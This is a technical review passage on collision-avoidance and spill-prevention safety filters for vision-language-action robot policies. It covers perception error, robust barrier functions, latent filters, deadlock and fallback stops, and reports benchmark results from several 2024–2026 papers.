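On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS under the same protocol. Without the points on the held object, its rate fell to 76.7%. On this benchmark, then, guarding the object in the hand contributed far more than the rest of VLPSA's advantage over AEGIS. The gain had a price, because VLPSA completed the task in only 55.5% of episodes against 68.1% for AEGIS. The share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions was about the same, 52.1% and 54.4%.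 (*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), which builds the barrier into the process that generates the actions, reports 82.8% avoidance and 81.6% completion in its own tests on SafeLIBERO.)

Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the held object stays clear of obstacles if it doesn't shift in the grip, the points surround it completely, and the map of the scene contains every obstacle at its full size. They trace the remaining collisions in simulation to broken assumptions, when an object slipped in the gripper or an obstacle was never in view, and to poor velocity tracking, when contact with the simulator's simplified shapes pushed the arm off its commanded motion. On a real Franka arm, they ran π0.5 with the filter at 150 updates a second while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. The arm moved a banana to a bowl twice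 in one continuous trial, and $h$ stayed positive throughout. This shows that the filter can work on hardware for the whole arm and its load, but a single trial can't give a collision rate.

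## How the guard is told where the hazards are

The barrier theorems assume that the filter has the correct position and size of every obstacle. Tölle and colleagues met this assumption by drawing the obstacle boxes themselves. When the scene changes, the robot has to get this information from its sensors, and errors can enter at every step between the sensor and the constraint.

### From camera image to inequality

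The system in *Your Model Already Knows* shows the usual steps. As in the automatic method that Tölle and colleagues planned, a segmentation network outlines the objects in the camera images, and depth measurements turn the outlines into points in space. At the start of a run, the system fits the smallest ellipsoid around each object's points. The filter gets its distance from

$$h = n^T(c_R - c_O) - \sqrt{n^TQ_Rn} - \sqrt{n^TQ_On}.$$

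Here $c_R$ and $c_O$ are the centres of the hand's and the obstacle's ellipsoids, and the matrices $Q_R$ and $Q_O$ describe their shapes. The unit vector $n$ points from the obstacle towards the hand, and each square root is an ellipsoid's half-width along $n$. For two spheres with radii of 8 and 4 centimetres and centres 20 centimetres apart, $h$ is 8 centimetres. When the hand moves, $h$ changes at the rate $n^T\dot{c}_R$, so $n$ is the gradient used in the barrier inequality.

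Other guards enclose objects in boxes or spheres, or use a distance field, which is a grid that stores the distance from each cell to the nearest obstacle. A guard that uses a grid computes the gradient from the differences between neighbouring cells. All these representations depend on the same measurements.

If the segmentation network misses an object, the filter has no inequality for it, and the arm can move through that space at full speed. A wider safety margin doesn't help, because the margin surrounds only the objects the network found.

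Transparent objects cause depth errors. Depth cameras rely on light reflected from a surface, but much of the light passes through a drinking glass. The camera may return no depth, or the depth of the wall behind the glass. Even if the network outlines the glass perfectly, the ellipsoid for the glass can end up at the wall.

Hidden surfaces make the estimated shape too small. Suppose a single camera, level with a drinks can 8 centimetres across, records points only on the can's front half. The smallest ellipsoid around those points ends about 2 centimetres short of the can's back, so a hand that reaches around from behind could touch the can while $h$ is still positive. A second camera on the other side fixes this, unless the arm blocks its view.

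*ESCAPE* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a partial view can matter, although it studied learned motion planners, not guards. The planner from *Deep Reactive Policy* was tested on 937 simulated reaching problems in clutter. It reached the target without a collision in 79% of them with points from the whole scene, but in only 57% with points from external cameras. *ESCAPE*'s own planner, which uses depth sensors mounted along the arm, succeeded in 84%. It was also trained differently, so the sensors may not explain the whole gain. A guard could use such sensors too, since they stay close to the surfaces that the arm might hit.

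The guard's information about hazards can also go out of date. After the first image, the system in *Your Model Already Knows* updates only the centre of each ellipsoid, so a bottle that falls over is still represented by an upright ellipsoid. When the arm blocks the view of an object, the system continues to use the object's last known position. If the object is moving at 0.5 metres per second, that position is 25 centimetres off after half a second.

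Leaving a held object out of the robot model causes a similar error, as VLPSA's results showed. If a bread knife extends 20 centimetres beyond the gripper, the calculated gap can be 20 centimetres too large.

### How error and delay use up the margin

Suppose the cameras place an obstacle 3 centimetres too far from the hand. The obstacle approaches at 0.5 metres per second, and each measurement is 0.1 seconds old when it affects the robot's motion. The total error is

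$$0.03 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.08 \text{ metres}.$$

The hand in the barrier example had to stay at least 5 centimetres from the obstacle. With this error, the calculated distance is still 8 centimetres when the hand touches the obstacle, so the filter does not detect a violation before the collision.

A delay of 0.1 seconds is realistic. In *Your Model Already Knows*, perception and filtering take 49 milliseconds per step, and the robot then carries out the command for another 50. By the end of the step, the measurement behind the command is about 0.1 seconds old, not counting the delay inside the camera. A guard that also estimates the obstacle's velocity can predict where the obstacle is now. If the estimate is off by 0.1 metres per second, the delay reduces the margin by 1 centimetre instead of 5.

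### Building the error into the constraint

A designer who knows that the distance error is at most $e$ can subtract $e$ from the measured distance $\hat{d}$. With a required clearance of 5 centimetres and $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the fastest permitted approach becomes

$$2(\hat{d} - 0.05 - e).$$

For $e = 0.08$ metres, the limit at a measured distance of 30 centimetres falls from 0.5 to 0.34 metres per second, and the hand stops at a measured 13 centimetres.

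The robot loses this space even when the measurement is exact. A hand 10 centimetres wide could previously pass between two objects 20 centimetres apart, but now needs a gap of 36 centimetres. In the medium task of Tölle and colleagues, the tennis ball lay about 10 centimetres from a cardboard box, so the hand could no longer reach the ball.

Subtracting a distance is enough when the hand moves straight at the obstacle. In general, a position error also changes the direction in which the guard should steer. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, separate the two effects by writing the barrier condition as

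$$a(x) + b(x)\,u \geq 0,$$

where $x$ is the true state, $u$ is the command and $b(x)$ describes what the command does to the barrier. The term $a(x)$ contains the rest, namely the motion that the robot already has and the allowance $\alpha(h)$. The guard has only an estimate $\hat{x}$ and a bound on its error, which together define a set of possible states.

*Point-based* methods evaluate the condition at $\hat{x}$ but require the left side to exceed a reserve instead of zero. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced one such method, whose constraint still leads to an efficiently solvable optimization problem. Rober and colleagues note that a valid barrier of this kind may not exist when the error is large, and that simpler versions with a fixed reserve can allow collisions.

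*Set-based* methods require the condition to hold for every possible state. This is safer but can leave the robot stuck. If an obstacle that appears straight ahead might be slightly to the left or right, swerving either way could cause a collision, so the robot slows down or stops.

Rober and colleagues combine the two approaches in what they call a drift-measurement-robust barrier. It uses the worst case of $a(x)$ over all possible states but evaluates $b$ only at the estimate. The only term that can make the command unsafe is $[b(x) - b(\hat{x})]\,u$, the error in the command's effect. After choosing a command, the guard can calculate this term's worst case. If the constraint has enough slack to cover it, the command satisfies the true barrier condition. In a second version, a trained network sets how much slack is required, which is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee.

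They tested the filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle, with 1,000 runs per setting. The table gives the results at a noise setting of 0.3, which corresponded to position errors of up to 30 centimetres in a simpler planar test.

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Average time to goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.5 ms |
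| Point-based, adaptive reserve | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.5 ms |
| Set-based | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45 ms |
| Drift-measurement-robust | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.3 ms |
| Learned reserve | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.6 ms |

The robust filters delayed the quadrotor only slightly here because it had plenty of room to fly around a single obstacle. They would delay a robot arm in a cluttered cupboard more.

Rober and colleagues also ran a four-legged robot past two obstacles, ten times with a standard barrier and ten times with the learned reserve. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot collided in three runs with the standard barrier and in none with the learned reserve. With so few runs, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the two barriers were equally safe. The researchers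 also set the error bound to cover the errors they knew about.

When a neural network locates the obstacles, the hard part is knowing a correct bound on its error. The 2020 paper relates the worst-case error of a learned perception model to how densely its training data cover the situation. In a situation unlike the training data, a correct bound could therefore be so wide that the robot can hardly move.

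### Choosing which objects to avoid

The guard also has to identify the object the robot is supposed to grasp, so that it can leave that object without a barrier. AEGIS identifies the object once, at the start of an episode, with a separate model. *Your Model Already Knows*, from June 2026, instead uses signals from inside the policy and updates the choice at every step.

The policy, π0.5, is a transformer, a network with many *attention heads*. Each head assigns weights that determine how much each patch of an image contributes to the next stage of the calculation. The researchers recorded every head during four episodes and picked the one that put the most weight on the object the robot was about to grasp or the place where it was about to put something. The filter adds up this head's weight on each object over recent images and divides the sum by the object's area in the image to get a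 score. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats it as the target and gives all the others barriers. Otherwise, every object gets a barrier. Extracting the weights takes 0.8 milliseconds.

The researchers tested the filter on SafeLIBERO with added obstacles that move for 1.5 seconds and then stop. They compared it with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. The table averages the results over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

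| Filter | Static obstacles: collision / completed without collision | Moving obstacles: collision / completed without collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% / 15.8% | 76.3% / 21.4% |
| Exact position, start only | 20.8% / 59.4% | 70.8% / 25.5% |
| Attention-guided | 27.4% / 56.8% | 26.9% / 55.8% |

The paper's headline improvement of 43% is a 43-percentage-point difference in collision rates with moving obstacles. Much of it probably arises because the comparison filter uses an outdated position and keeps guarding an empty spot after the obstacle has moved. With static obstacles, the attention-guided filter collided somewhat more often than the comparison filter, because it had to find the obstacles and the target without help from the simulator. The paper attributes the remaining collisions to perception errors and the unguarded parts of the arm, and presents $h$ as a practical margin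 without a formal guarantee.

A guard that relies on the policy's attention can also repeat the policy's mistakes. Suppose the instruction is to pick up a pear, but the policy moves the hand towards a wine glass. The attention is then probably on the glass, so the guard treats the glass as the target and removes its barrier. If the policy chose the wrong object in 5% of runs and an independent detector also failed in 5%, both would fail together in only 0.25% of runs. If the guard copies the policy's choice, the joint failure rate can approach 5%.

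The paper's data suggest that this risk is real. In 80 episodes of long tasks, the researchers measured how much attention the correct target received early on. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one scored higher 89% of the time. They conclude that a better policy could also improve the filter, but the result also means that the attention is least reliable when the policy is failing. Putting barriers around every object when none has a clear lead helps if the attention is spread out, but not if it is firmly on the wrong object. A designer could reduce the risk by having a separate model identify the object in the instruction, and keeping the barrier whenever that object differs from the one receiving the most attention.

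### Keeping a full cup away from a laptop

Some hazards depend on more than distance. A robot can safely carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a cup of water. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose such constraints and a barrier filter to enforce them.

The system builds a map of the scene from 50 to 200 images and labels each object. For each pairing of a held object with an object in the scene, it asks the language model GPT-4o whether any of 12 spatial relationships, such as "above" or "around", would be unsafe. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answer includes "above". The system then copies the laptop's points upwards to beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points. The barrier keeps the robot's hand out of this shape.

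The language model also selects places where the robot needs extra caution. There the filter uses a smaller $\alpha$, for example $h^2/4$ instead of $h^2$, which cuts the permitted approach rate to a quarter.

Brunke and colleagues treat keeping the cup upright differently, as a soft constraint. They penalize tilting and fast rotation in the filter's objective, because a hard constraint could leave the filter without a solution. The median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, but a slow tilt can also spill water.

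They checked the language model against more than 50 constraints they wrote themselves. With one question per prompt, it found 99% of the correct constraints, and 60% of its proposals were correct. For a guard, unnecessary constraints are better than missed ones, since they only reduce the free space. However, they adjusted the prompt on this same set until the accuracy was high enough, so the model may miss more constraints in new scenes.

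In the main test, a person steered a real Franka arm along 40 trajectories for each type of filter. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm violated a constraint 42% of the time under a filter that enforced only geometric limits. With the full filter, it violated none in all 40 trajectories. This is good evidence that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but it doesn't show that those constraints were the right ones. If the system mistakes the laptop for a book, the language model may not propose a constraint, and the robot can carry water over the laptop without a recorded violation. Brunke and colleagues also demonstrated the filter with learned policies in a kitchen, where it stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave. All the scenes were static, and the system knew the shapes of the held objects in advance.

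### Learning the boundary for spills

A barrier can keep a cup away from a laptop, but it is much harder to write a formula for when sweets slide out of an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced *latent safety filters* for spills, breakages and falling objects. They rely on a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a *latent*, and predicts how an action will change the latent.

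People label recorded images as failures or not. A second network learns from these labels a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative when the latent $z$ shows a failure. The system then learns a value function that satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted latent after action $a$. This value is the worst margin that the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. It can be negative before anything has spilled, as with the car two feet from a wall in the first section. The filter replaces an action if the resulting value would be too low.

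*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) tested such filters on a real arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets. The unfiltered policy spilled sweets in 62% of 60 trials. With each of the three filters, the arm spilled none, which puts the spill rate for each filter below about 5% at 95% confidence in trials like these. The best filter also raised the success rate from 38% to 80%.

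But these results depend on the training data. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, Nakamura and colleagues left motions from the task out of the value function's training, and the filter allowed spills in 20% of trials. They state that the learned components rule out formal safety guarantees. An engineer using an ellipsoid and a barrier can at least check whether the ellipsoid encloses the object, but there is no comparable check for a learned latent. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that the filter relies on futures predicted by the world model, whose training data may contain no example of the robot entering a failure.

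A statistical method called *conformal calibration* replaces part of the lost guarantee. The designer collects unsafe actions that were not used to train the filter and sets the threshold so that the filter accepts only a small share of them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) used 598 such actions and a limit of 2%. A new unsafe action then has at most a 2% chance of passing, averaged over possible calibration sets, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the calibration actions. The bound therefore does not cover out-of-distribution situations. The risk that an unsafe action passes also grows with the number proposed. If the policy proposes 35 unsafe actions and each has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%.

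Mootz and colleagues also show that an average can hide a blind spot. In a simulated maze, a planner steered a ball past a block that appeared only in the camera images. The researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. They calibrated three filters to the same 2% limit.

| Input to the filter | Scene pairs told apart | Unsafe actions accepted, block hazards only | Safe actions refused |
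|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent | 0% | 15.3% | 30% |
| A shared latent, also trained on safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A latent from a separate network | 86% | 2.9% | 16% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall. But the planner's latent did not encode the block, so the filter that used it accepted many of the actions that would have hit the block. In 116 of the 600 pairs, it accepted the action in both scenes. Training a separate network on the safety labels largely solved the problem. The experiment covers only one simulated maze and one world model, but it shows how a guard can miss a hazard when it relies on the representation used by the system it is supposed to check.

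The same risk applies to newer filters whose constraints can change at run time. *AnySafe* (2025) takes an image of the state to avoid, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* takes a written constraint. The second filter uses π0.5's image and language encoder, so if π0.5 is also the policy, the filter and the policy both lack any information that the encoder discards. The paper reports that the filter transfers only partially to constraints outside its training data.

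An engineer can combine the two kinds of guard by running the latent filter first and the analytic barrier last. The geometric limits then hold under the barrier's assumptions, whatever the latent filter outputs. However, the barrier may change a motion that the latent filter selected to prevent a spill.

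## What an intervention does to the task and to the policy

A correction that prevents a collision also changes where the robot is, and the learned policy has to continue from there. Often the correction causes a small detour that adds a few seconds, as when π0 worked next to the cardboard box. Sometimes the guard stops the robot altogether. If the policy keeps commanding motion toward an obstacle and the guard blocks every step, the robot is in a *deadlock*. A correction may also leave the robot in a safe state that is unlike the demonstrations, and the policy performs worse in such states.

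In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 from 46 starting positions in a simulated task, once alone and once with a barrier filter. The robot had to pick up a mango and put it down without disturbing a protected object. It succeeded both times from 32 positions and failed both times from one. With the filter, five failures became successes and eight successes became failures, which suggests that a guard can help a task as well as spoil it. The difference between eight and five could easily be chance, and some outcomes may have changed only because the policy's output is partly random.

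### Deadlock in front of a wall

Suppose the target is directly behind a wall, and the policy moves the hand straight towards the target at 0.2 metres per second. Once the hand reaches its minimum distance from the wall, the barrier condition forbids any further approach. The quadratic-program filter selects the permitted command nearest to the policy's, which is zero because the policy's command has no sideways part. The hand stops, so the next camera image is almost the same as the last, and the policy outputs almost the same command. The filter reduces that to zero too, and this repeats until time runs out.

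At a flat wall, the hand still gets stuck if it is slightly off to one side. When it is 5 centimetres to the left of the point opposite the target, the policy's command points slightly to the right. The filter removes the forward part of the command, and the rest slides the hand to the right until it stops opposite the target. A round post's surface curves away, so a hand that starts slightly off centre slides further off and gets past.

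For a policy that always heads straight for its target at speed $v$, a small sideways offset $s$ from the stopping point changes at the rate

$$\dot{s} = v\,s\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1}{L}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the radius of curvature of the forbidden region at that point and $L$ is the distance from there to the target. The offset shrinks, and the hand is trapped, whenever $\rho$ is larger than $L$. Seen from above, an ellipse 40 centimetres wide and 10 deep has a radius of curvature of 80 centimetres at the middle of its long side. It therefore traps the hand for any target behind it that is less than 80 centimetres from that side, unless the hand can get over the top. A guard that encloses a long, thin object in an ellipsoid creates exactly this shape.

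No purely local controller can guarantee that it will find a way around every obstacle. Such a controller computes its command from the current state, the target and the nearest surfaces. In the middle of a wide wall, these inputs are the same whether the only gap is on the left or on the right, so a fixed preference for one side fails in one of the two cases. A controller without memory also can't try one side and then the other, because it makes the same choice whenever it returns to the same state.

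Riemannian motion policies have the same limitation. If no behaviour in the blend commands sideways motion, the weighted average contains none, and the RMPflow theorem does not rule out the robot stopping short of its goal. Geometric fabrics share the limitation once they include an ordinary push to stop a hand heading straight for a wall.

### Targets inside the margin

Sometimes the robot cannot go around a protected object because the target is too close to it. In one of Cui and colleagues' harder tasks, π0.5 had to pick up an onion that lay among bottles. It succeeded in 81.3% of trials alone, but in only 1.3% with AEGIS, the barrier filter from the *VLSA* paper. In one trial that they replayed, AEGIS made 80 corrections over 300 control steps. Each correction moved the gripper away from the bottles and therefore also from the onion, until the trial timed out.

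In at least 99.3% of trials, with or without AEGIS, the policy caused no contact that the benchmark penalizes. The guard therefore had almost nothing to prevent, and it lowered task success with almost no safety benefit in return. A test that counted only collisions would not have shown this loss.

### Safe but unfamiliar states

AEGIS estimates obstacle positions from camera images, so poor perception might explain such failures. To check this, Cui and colleagues ran a similar barrier filter with exact positions from the simulator. The table gives the success rate and a contact cost, which increases with every step the robot spends touching a protected object. Each entry covers 150 trials.

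| Task | π0.5 alone: success / cost | With AEGIS | With exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 8.0% / 65.9 | 7.3% / 89.3 | 0% / 67.0 |
| Mango | 89.3% / 33.9 | 88.0% / 11.2 | 50.7% / 97.5 |
| Onion | 81.3% / 0.07 | 1.3% / 0 | 0% / 0 |

The collapse happened even with exact positions, and the filter's margins may have contributed to it. They appear to total 9 centimetres around each object, including the size of the hand. If so, the hand couldn't pass between two bottles less than 18 centimetres apart.

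The mango task is the most informative. With AEGIS, the success rate hardly changed and the contact cost fell by two thirds, so the robot made only small detours. With the other filter, the success rate fell by more than a third and the contact cost almost tripled. A filter that only blocked the robot's progress should have reduced contact, so the increase suggests that the corrections moved the robot into states that were unfamiliar to the policy, where it performed badly.

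This explanation is plausible but unproven. The filter changed only the hand's position and modelled the hand as a small sphere, so contact by the fingers or forearm could also have raised the cost. The software's correction counters stayed at zero in these runs, so the researchers had to infer that the filter was active from the large difference in outcomes between runs with and without it.

### A correction in the middle of a chunk

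Action chunks add another problem, because the later commands in a chunk don't account for the guard's changes to earlier ones. Suppose a chunk contains ten small changes of position. The first five each move the hand 2 centimetres to the right, and the other five lower it onto a cup. If the guard removes 4 centimetres of the sideways motion to protect a bottle, the remaining commands lower the hand 4 centimetres to the left of the cup.

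If the chunk instead contains absolute positions, the next command includes the missing 4 centimetres in addition to its own motion. At 15 commands a second, making up that distance in one step requires the hand to move 60 centimetres per second faster, right after the guard has slowed it near an obstacle.

The obvious remedy is to discard the rest of the chunk after a significant correction and run the policy again. This requires a fast policy, and it won't prevent every failure. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the policy replanned at every step, so outdated chunks can't explain why the filter failed on the onion.

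Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, correct the whole chunk at once. In an appendix to their benchmark, they argue that filtering each command separately overreacts to small disturbances and makes the motion jerky. Their filter chooses all $H$ commands of the chunk together by minimizing

$$\sum_k\|u_k - u_k^{\text{policy}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k\|u_k - u_{k-1}\|^2 + \rho\sum_k\xi_k$$

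subject to

$$h(z_{k+1}) \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(z_k) - \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \geq 0,$$

where $z_k$ is the predicted state at step $k$ and $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety distance. The first term keeps the chunk close to the policy's, and the second penalizes sudden changes between commands. Without the slack $\xi_k$, the constraint would let the robot use up at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its remaining clearance in each step. Because the filter considers the whole chunk, it can start to turn before the hand reaches the obstacle.

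The slack makes safety a soft constraint again. In the simplest case, the hand is already as close as the limit allows, and the chunk's only command would move it a distance $d$ closer. The solver chooses the distance $u$ that the hand may still move by minimizing $(u-d)^2 + \rho u$, which gives $u = d - \rho/2$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. With $\rho/2$ equal to 1 centimetre, the filter blocks a 1-centimetre step completely but lets 2 centimetres of a 3-centimetre step through. The paper describes the constraint as enforcing forward invariance, but it does so only when every slack is zero.

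The filter also runs only once per chunk, so it can't react to an obstacle that moves while the robot executes the chunk. An engineer could follow it with a fast filter that enforces the limit with a hard barrier, while the chunk-level filter keeps the motion smooth.

The only reported test is a demonstration on a real robot, in which π0 had to put a bowl on a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The robot knocked the bottle over without the filter, but went around the bottle and completed the task when the filter was on. The appendix doesn't report the number of trials, the success rate or how much smoother the motion became.

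### Choosing a way round

Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, address deadlock by adding a preferred route to the barrier filter. They point out that the command closest to the policy's own may not lead to a state from which the policy can finish the task.

Their method adds up the movements in the policy's chunk to predict the path of the hand. If the path enters the enlarged ellipsoid around an obstacle, the program constructs one route to the left and one to the right. Each has three waypoints, where the hand starts the detour, where it has passed the obstacle and where it rejoins the policy's path. A score rewards clearance and progress, and penalizes long detours and departures from the original path. The program picks the better route and then minimizes

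$$\|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|_W^2 + \lambda_r\|u^{xyz} - u_{\text{route}}\|^2$$

under the usual barrier condition. Here $u_{\text{route}}$ points to the next waypoint, $u^{xyz}$ is the part of the command that moves the hand without turning it, and $W$ weights the parts of the policy's command.

In the wall example, the policy commands 20 centimetres per second into the wall. Suppose the route term favours 10 centimetres per second sideways, and the two terms have equal weight. Their average is 10 forwards and 5 sideways, and the barrier removes the forward part. The hand leaves the deadlock at 5 centimetres per second sideways, and keeps going in that direction because the program stores the waypoint. The route is only a preference and the barrier is still a hard constraint, so a bad route can waste time but can't permit an unsafe command.

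Park and colleagues compared this method with AEGIS on the simulated SafeLIBERO benchmark, using π0.5 and running 10 episodes per task, for a total of 80 in each group of tasks.

| Group of tasks | AEGIS: collision-free / completed without collision | With route guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.8% / 52.5% | 66.3% / 53.8% |
| Goal | 83.8% / 73.8% | 81.3% / 67.5% |
| Object | 56.3% / 41.3% | 76.3% / 55.0% |
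| Long | 55.0% / 21.3% | 52.5% / 22.5% |
| Average | 64.7% / 47.2% | 69.1% / 49.7% |

The average gain of 2.5 percentage points in tasks completed without a collision is eight more episodes out of 320, which could easily be due to chance. The 20-point gain in avoidance on the Object tasks is harder to explain by chance, but it is the best result of four groups, and performance on the Goal tasks got worse. Episodes also took about 8% more steps on average. Park and colleagues don't report how many of AEGIS's failures were deadlocks, which route guidance is meant to solve, so the benchmark may contain few of them. Route guidance can't help with the onion, because every route ends inside the margin.

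### Keeping a checked stop ready

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) checks a stretch of the policy's plan before the robot carries it out. The policy plans 32 steps ahead, and the robot executes the first 8 or 16 before planning again. While the robot executes one stretch, a filter checks the next in two ways. First, in a *reachability analysis*, it computes a region that contains every point the arm could pass through and tests whether that region touches an obstacle. Second, it looks for a plan that brings the arm to a safe stop from the end of the stretch.

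If both checks succeed, the robot carries out the stretch and the filter stores the new stopping plan. If either fails, the robot follows the stopping plan from the previous cycle, which has already passed the same checks. The robot therefore always has a safe stopping plan, provided the initial one is safe and the model is correct.

The analysis also covers the time between steps. If a joint turns at 1 radian per second and can accelerate at up to 5 radians per second squared, it turns by at most 0.056 radians in the next 0.05 seconds. A point 70 centimetres from the axis then moves at most 3.9 centimetres, and the filter checks that whole range.

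Jung and colleagues take the acceleration bound from the demonstrations and add a small reserve. In an out-of-distribution situation, the policy might command an acceleration above this bound, and the computed region would then be too small. An engineer can avoid this by using the robot's physical acceleration limit instead, but this makes the region larger. The method also assumes that obstacles don't move, that their positions are known and that the filter can predict the next observation.

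In a simulated task, an arm had to pick a can out of clutter and put it in a bin. The researchers tested a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a plan, and ACT, a transformer that outputs action chunks. They ran 50 episodes for each of five training runs.

| Policy | Completed, without RAIL | Completed without a violation, without RAIL | Completed, with RAIL | Average steps, without / with RAIL |
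|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 68% | 723 / 1,385 |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% | 1,435 / 1,294 |

With RAIL, the robot had no collisions, so every completed episode was also safe. The diffusion policy's share of safe successes rose by 10 percentage points. Without the guard, the policy often pushed the clutter aside, but many of these episodes could be completed without contact.

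Randomness helped the diffusion policy get out of deadlocks. In one episode, it kept proposing unsafe plans until one happened to pass the check. A policy that always proposes the same plan for the same image would have stayed stuck. If 5% of the diffusion policy's proposals were safe and each was independent, it would need 20 on average to find a safe one, or about 8 seconds at the 0.42 seconds per plan measured on a real arm.

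RAIL worked better with shorter stretches of actions in a comparison of eight versions each of the diffusion policy and ACT. When the robot executed 8 steps at a time, RAIL raised the share of safe successes by an average of 9.3 points for the diffusion policy and 2.0 for ACT. At 16 steps, it raised the share by 2.3 points for the diffusion policy but lowered it by 7.2 for ACT. One likely reason is that a single unsafe move near the end of a 16-step stretch makes the filter reject the whole stretch.

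On a real Franka arm, the diffusion policy with RAIL moved a bottle past wine glasses and stacked blocks without a collision. Jung and colleagues don't say how many times they ran it.

### Regions certified by sampling

*X-Safe* is designed to avoid stopping the robot. It tests 1,024 random postures close to the current one in a simulator, cuts away the parts of joint space where it finds collisions, and repeats this up to 12 times. This leaves a small region with flat faces that should be almost free of collisions. The guard then scales down the policy's command according to the free space in the command's direction.

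Suppose the largest permitted step is 0.015 radians and the region ends after 0.006. The ratio is 0.4, so a command of 0.010 becomes 0.004. A command of 0.005 would have stayed inside the region, but the guard still shortens it to 0.002. The arm therefore slows down early, and commands that would leave the region don't all end at its edge, as they do under projection. If the region fails its statistical test, the guard moves the arm towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region.

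In simulation, replacing this fallback with a simple stop lowered the success rate from 66% to 44%, because the arm got stuck close to obstacles. The guard had used the fallback in only about 4% of time steps.

The simulated task was the can task from *RAIL*, with 200 episodes and a diffusion policy.

| Guard | Completed | Time steps in collision | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 |
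| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 |

X-Safe lost 7 percentage points of task success and RAIL lost 20, which supports the X-Safe paper's claim of less than half the performance loss. But the comparison covers one task on one simulated robot, and Jung and colleagues reported a loss of only 10 points and no collisions in their own tests of RAIL. The 0.04% collision rate in the X-Safe paper is a share of time steps, so it amounts to about 0.4 steps in collision per episode. The paper doesn't report how many episodes had collisions.

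On a second robot, a real xArm7, the researchers put a cylinder in the usual path of a policy trained without it. Without a guard, the arm hit something in all 25 runs and completed 52% of them. With X-Safe, it hit nothing in 25 runs, so the collision rate is below about 11% at 95% confidence, and it completed 44%. The failed runs ended in *livelock*, in which the policy kept moving the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback kept moving it away, so it never got past. The third "policy" in the paper's claim of two robots and three policies was a person who steered the xArm7 and deliberately tried to hit obstacles.

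The probabilistic guarantee applies to regions rather than to individual commands. For each region that passes the test, the probability that more than 2% of its volume is in collision should be at most 0.5%. These bounds add up to 8% over a chunk of 16 commands. After 200 commands, the total reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

A region that meets the bound can still contain a collision where the policy is heading. A 2% collision volume means a 2% risk only if the command is equally likely to land anywhere in the region. *X-Safe* states this assumption and considers it reasonable because the measured collision rate was low. But a policy that heads for an obstacle sends commands toward the part of the region where collisions are most likely. The guard tests 28 extra postures around the planned motion, which should help but isn't part of the proof.

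The reported settings also seem to fall short of the paper's own condition, which requires at least $2\ln(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon\tau^2)$ samples. With $\delta = 0.005$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.5$, that is about 2,100, but the guard used 1,024. With 1,024 samples, the same formula bounds the failure probability at about 8% per region, not 0.5%. More samples would fix this but would slow the guard somewhat.

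### When stopping is unsafe

RAIL and many other guards stop the robot as their fallback. This is usually a good choice for an arm on a fixed base among fixed objects, but stopping isn't always possible. The automatic system that saved the F-16 in the first section had to pull up, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

A load can make a sudden stop dangerous. In an earlier example, the barrier filter with $\gamma = 10$ needed to brake at 4 m/s². At that deceleration, the surface of a liquid tilts by about 22°, so in a mug 8 centimetres wide it rises 1.6 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing can push it higher. If the mug contains hot coffee and someone is sitting next to the robot, braking at 1 m/s² is safer, but the guard then has to start braking much earlier.

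If a guard locks a walking robot's joints in the middle of a step, the robot falls, possibly onto the person it was avoiding. In the simplest model of walking, a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and moves forwards at 0.5 metres per second has to place a foot about 15 centimetres ahead of that centre to come to rest.

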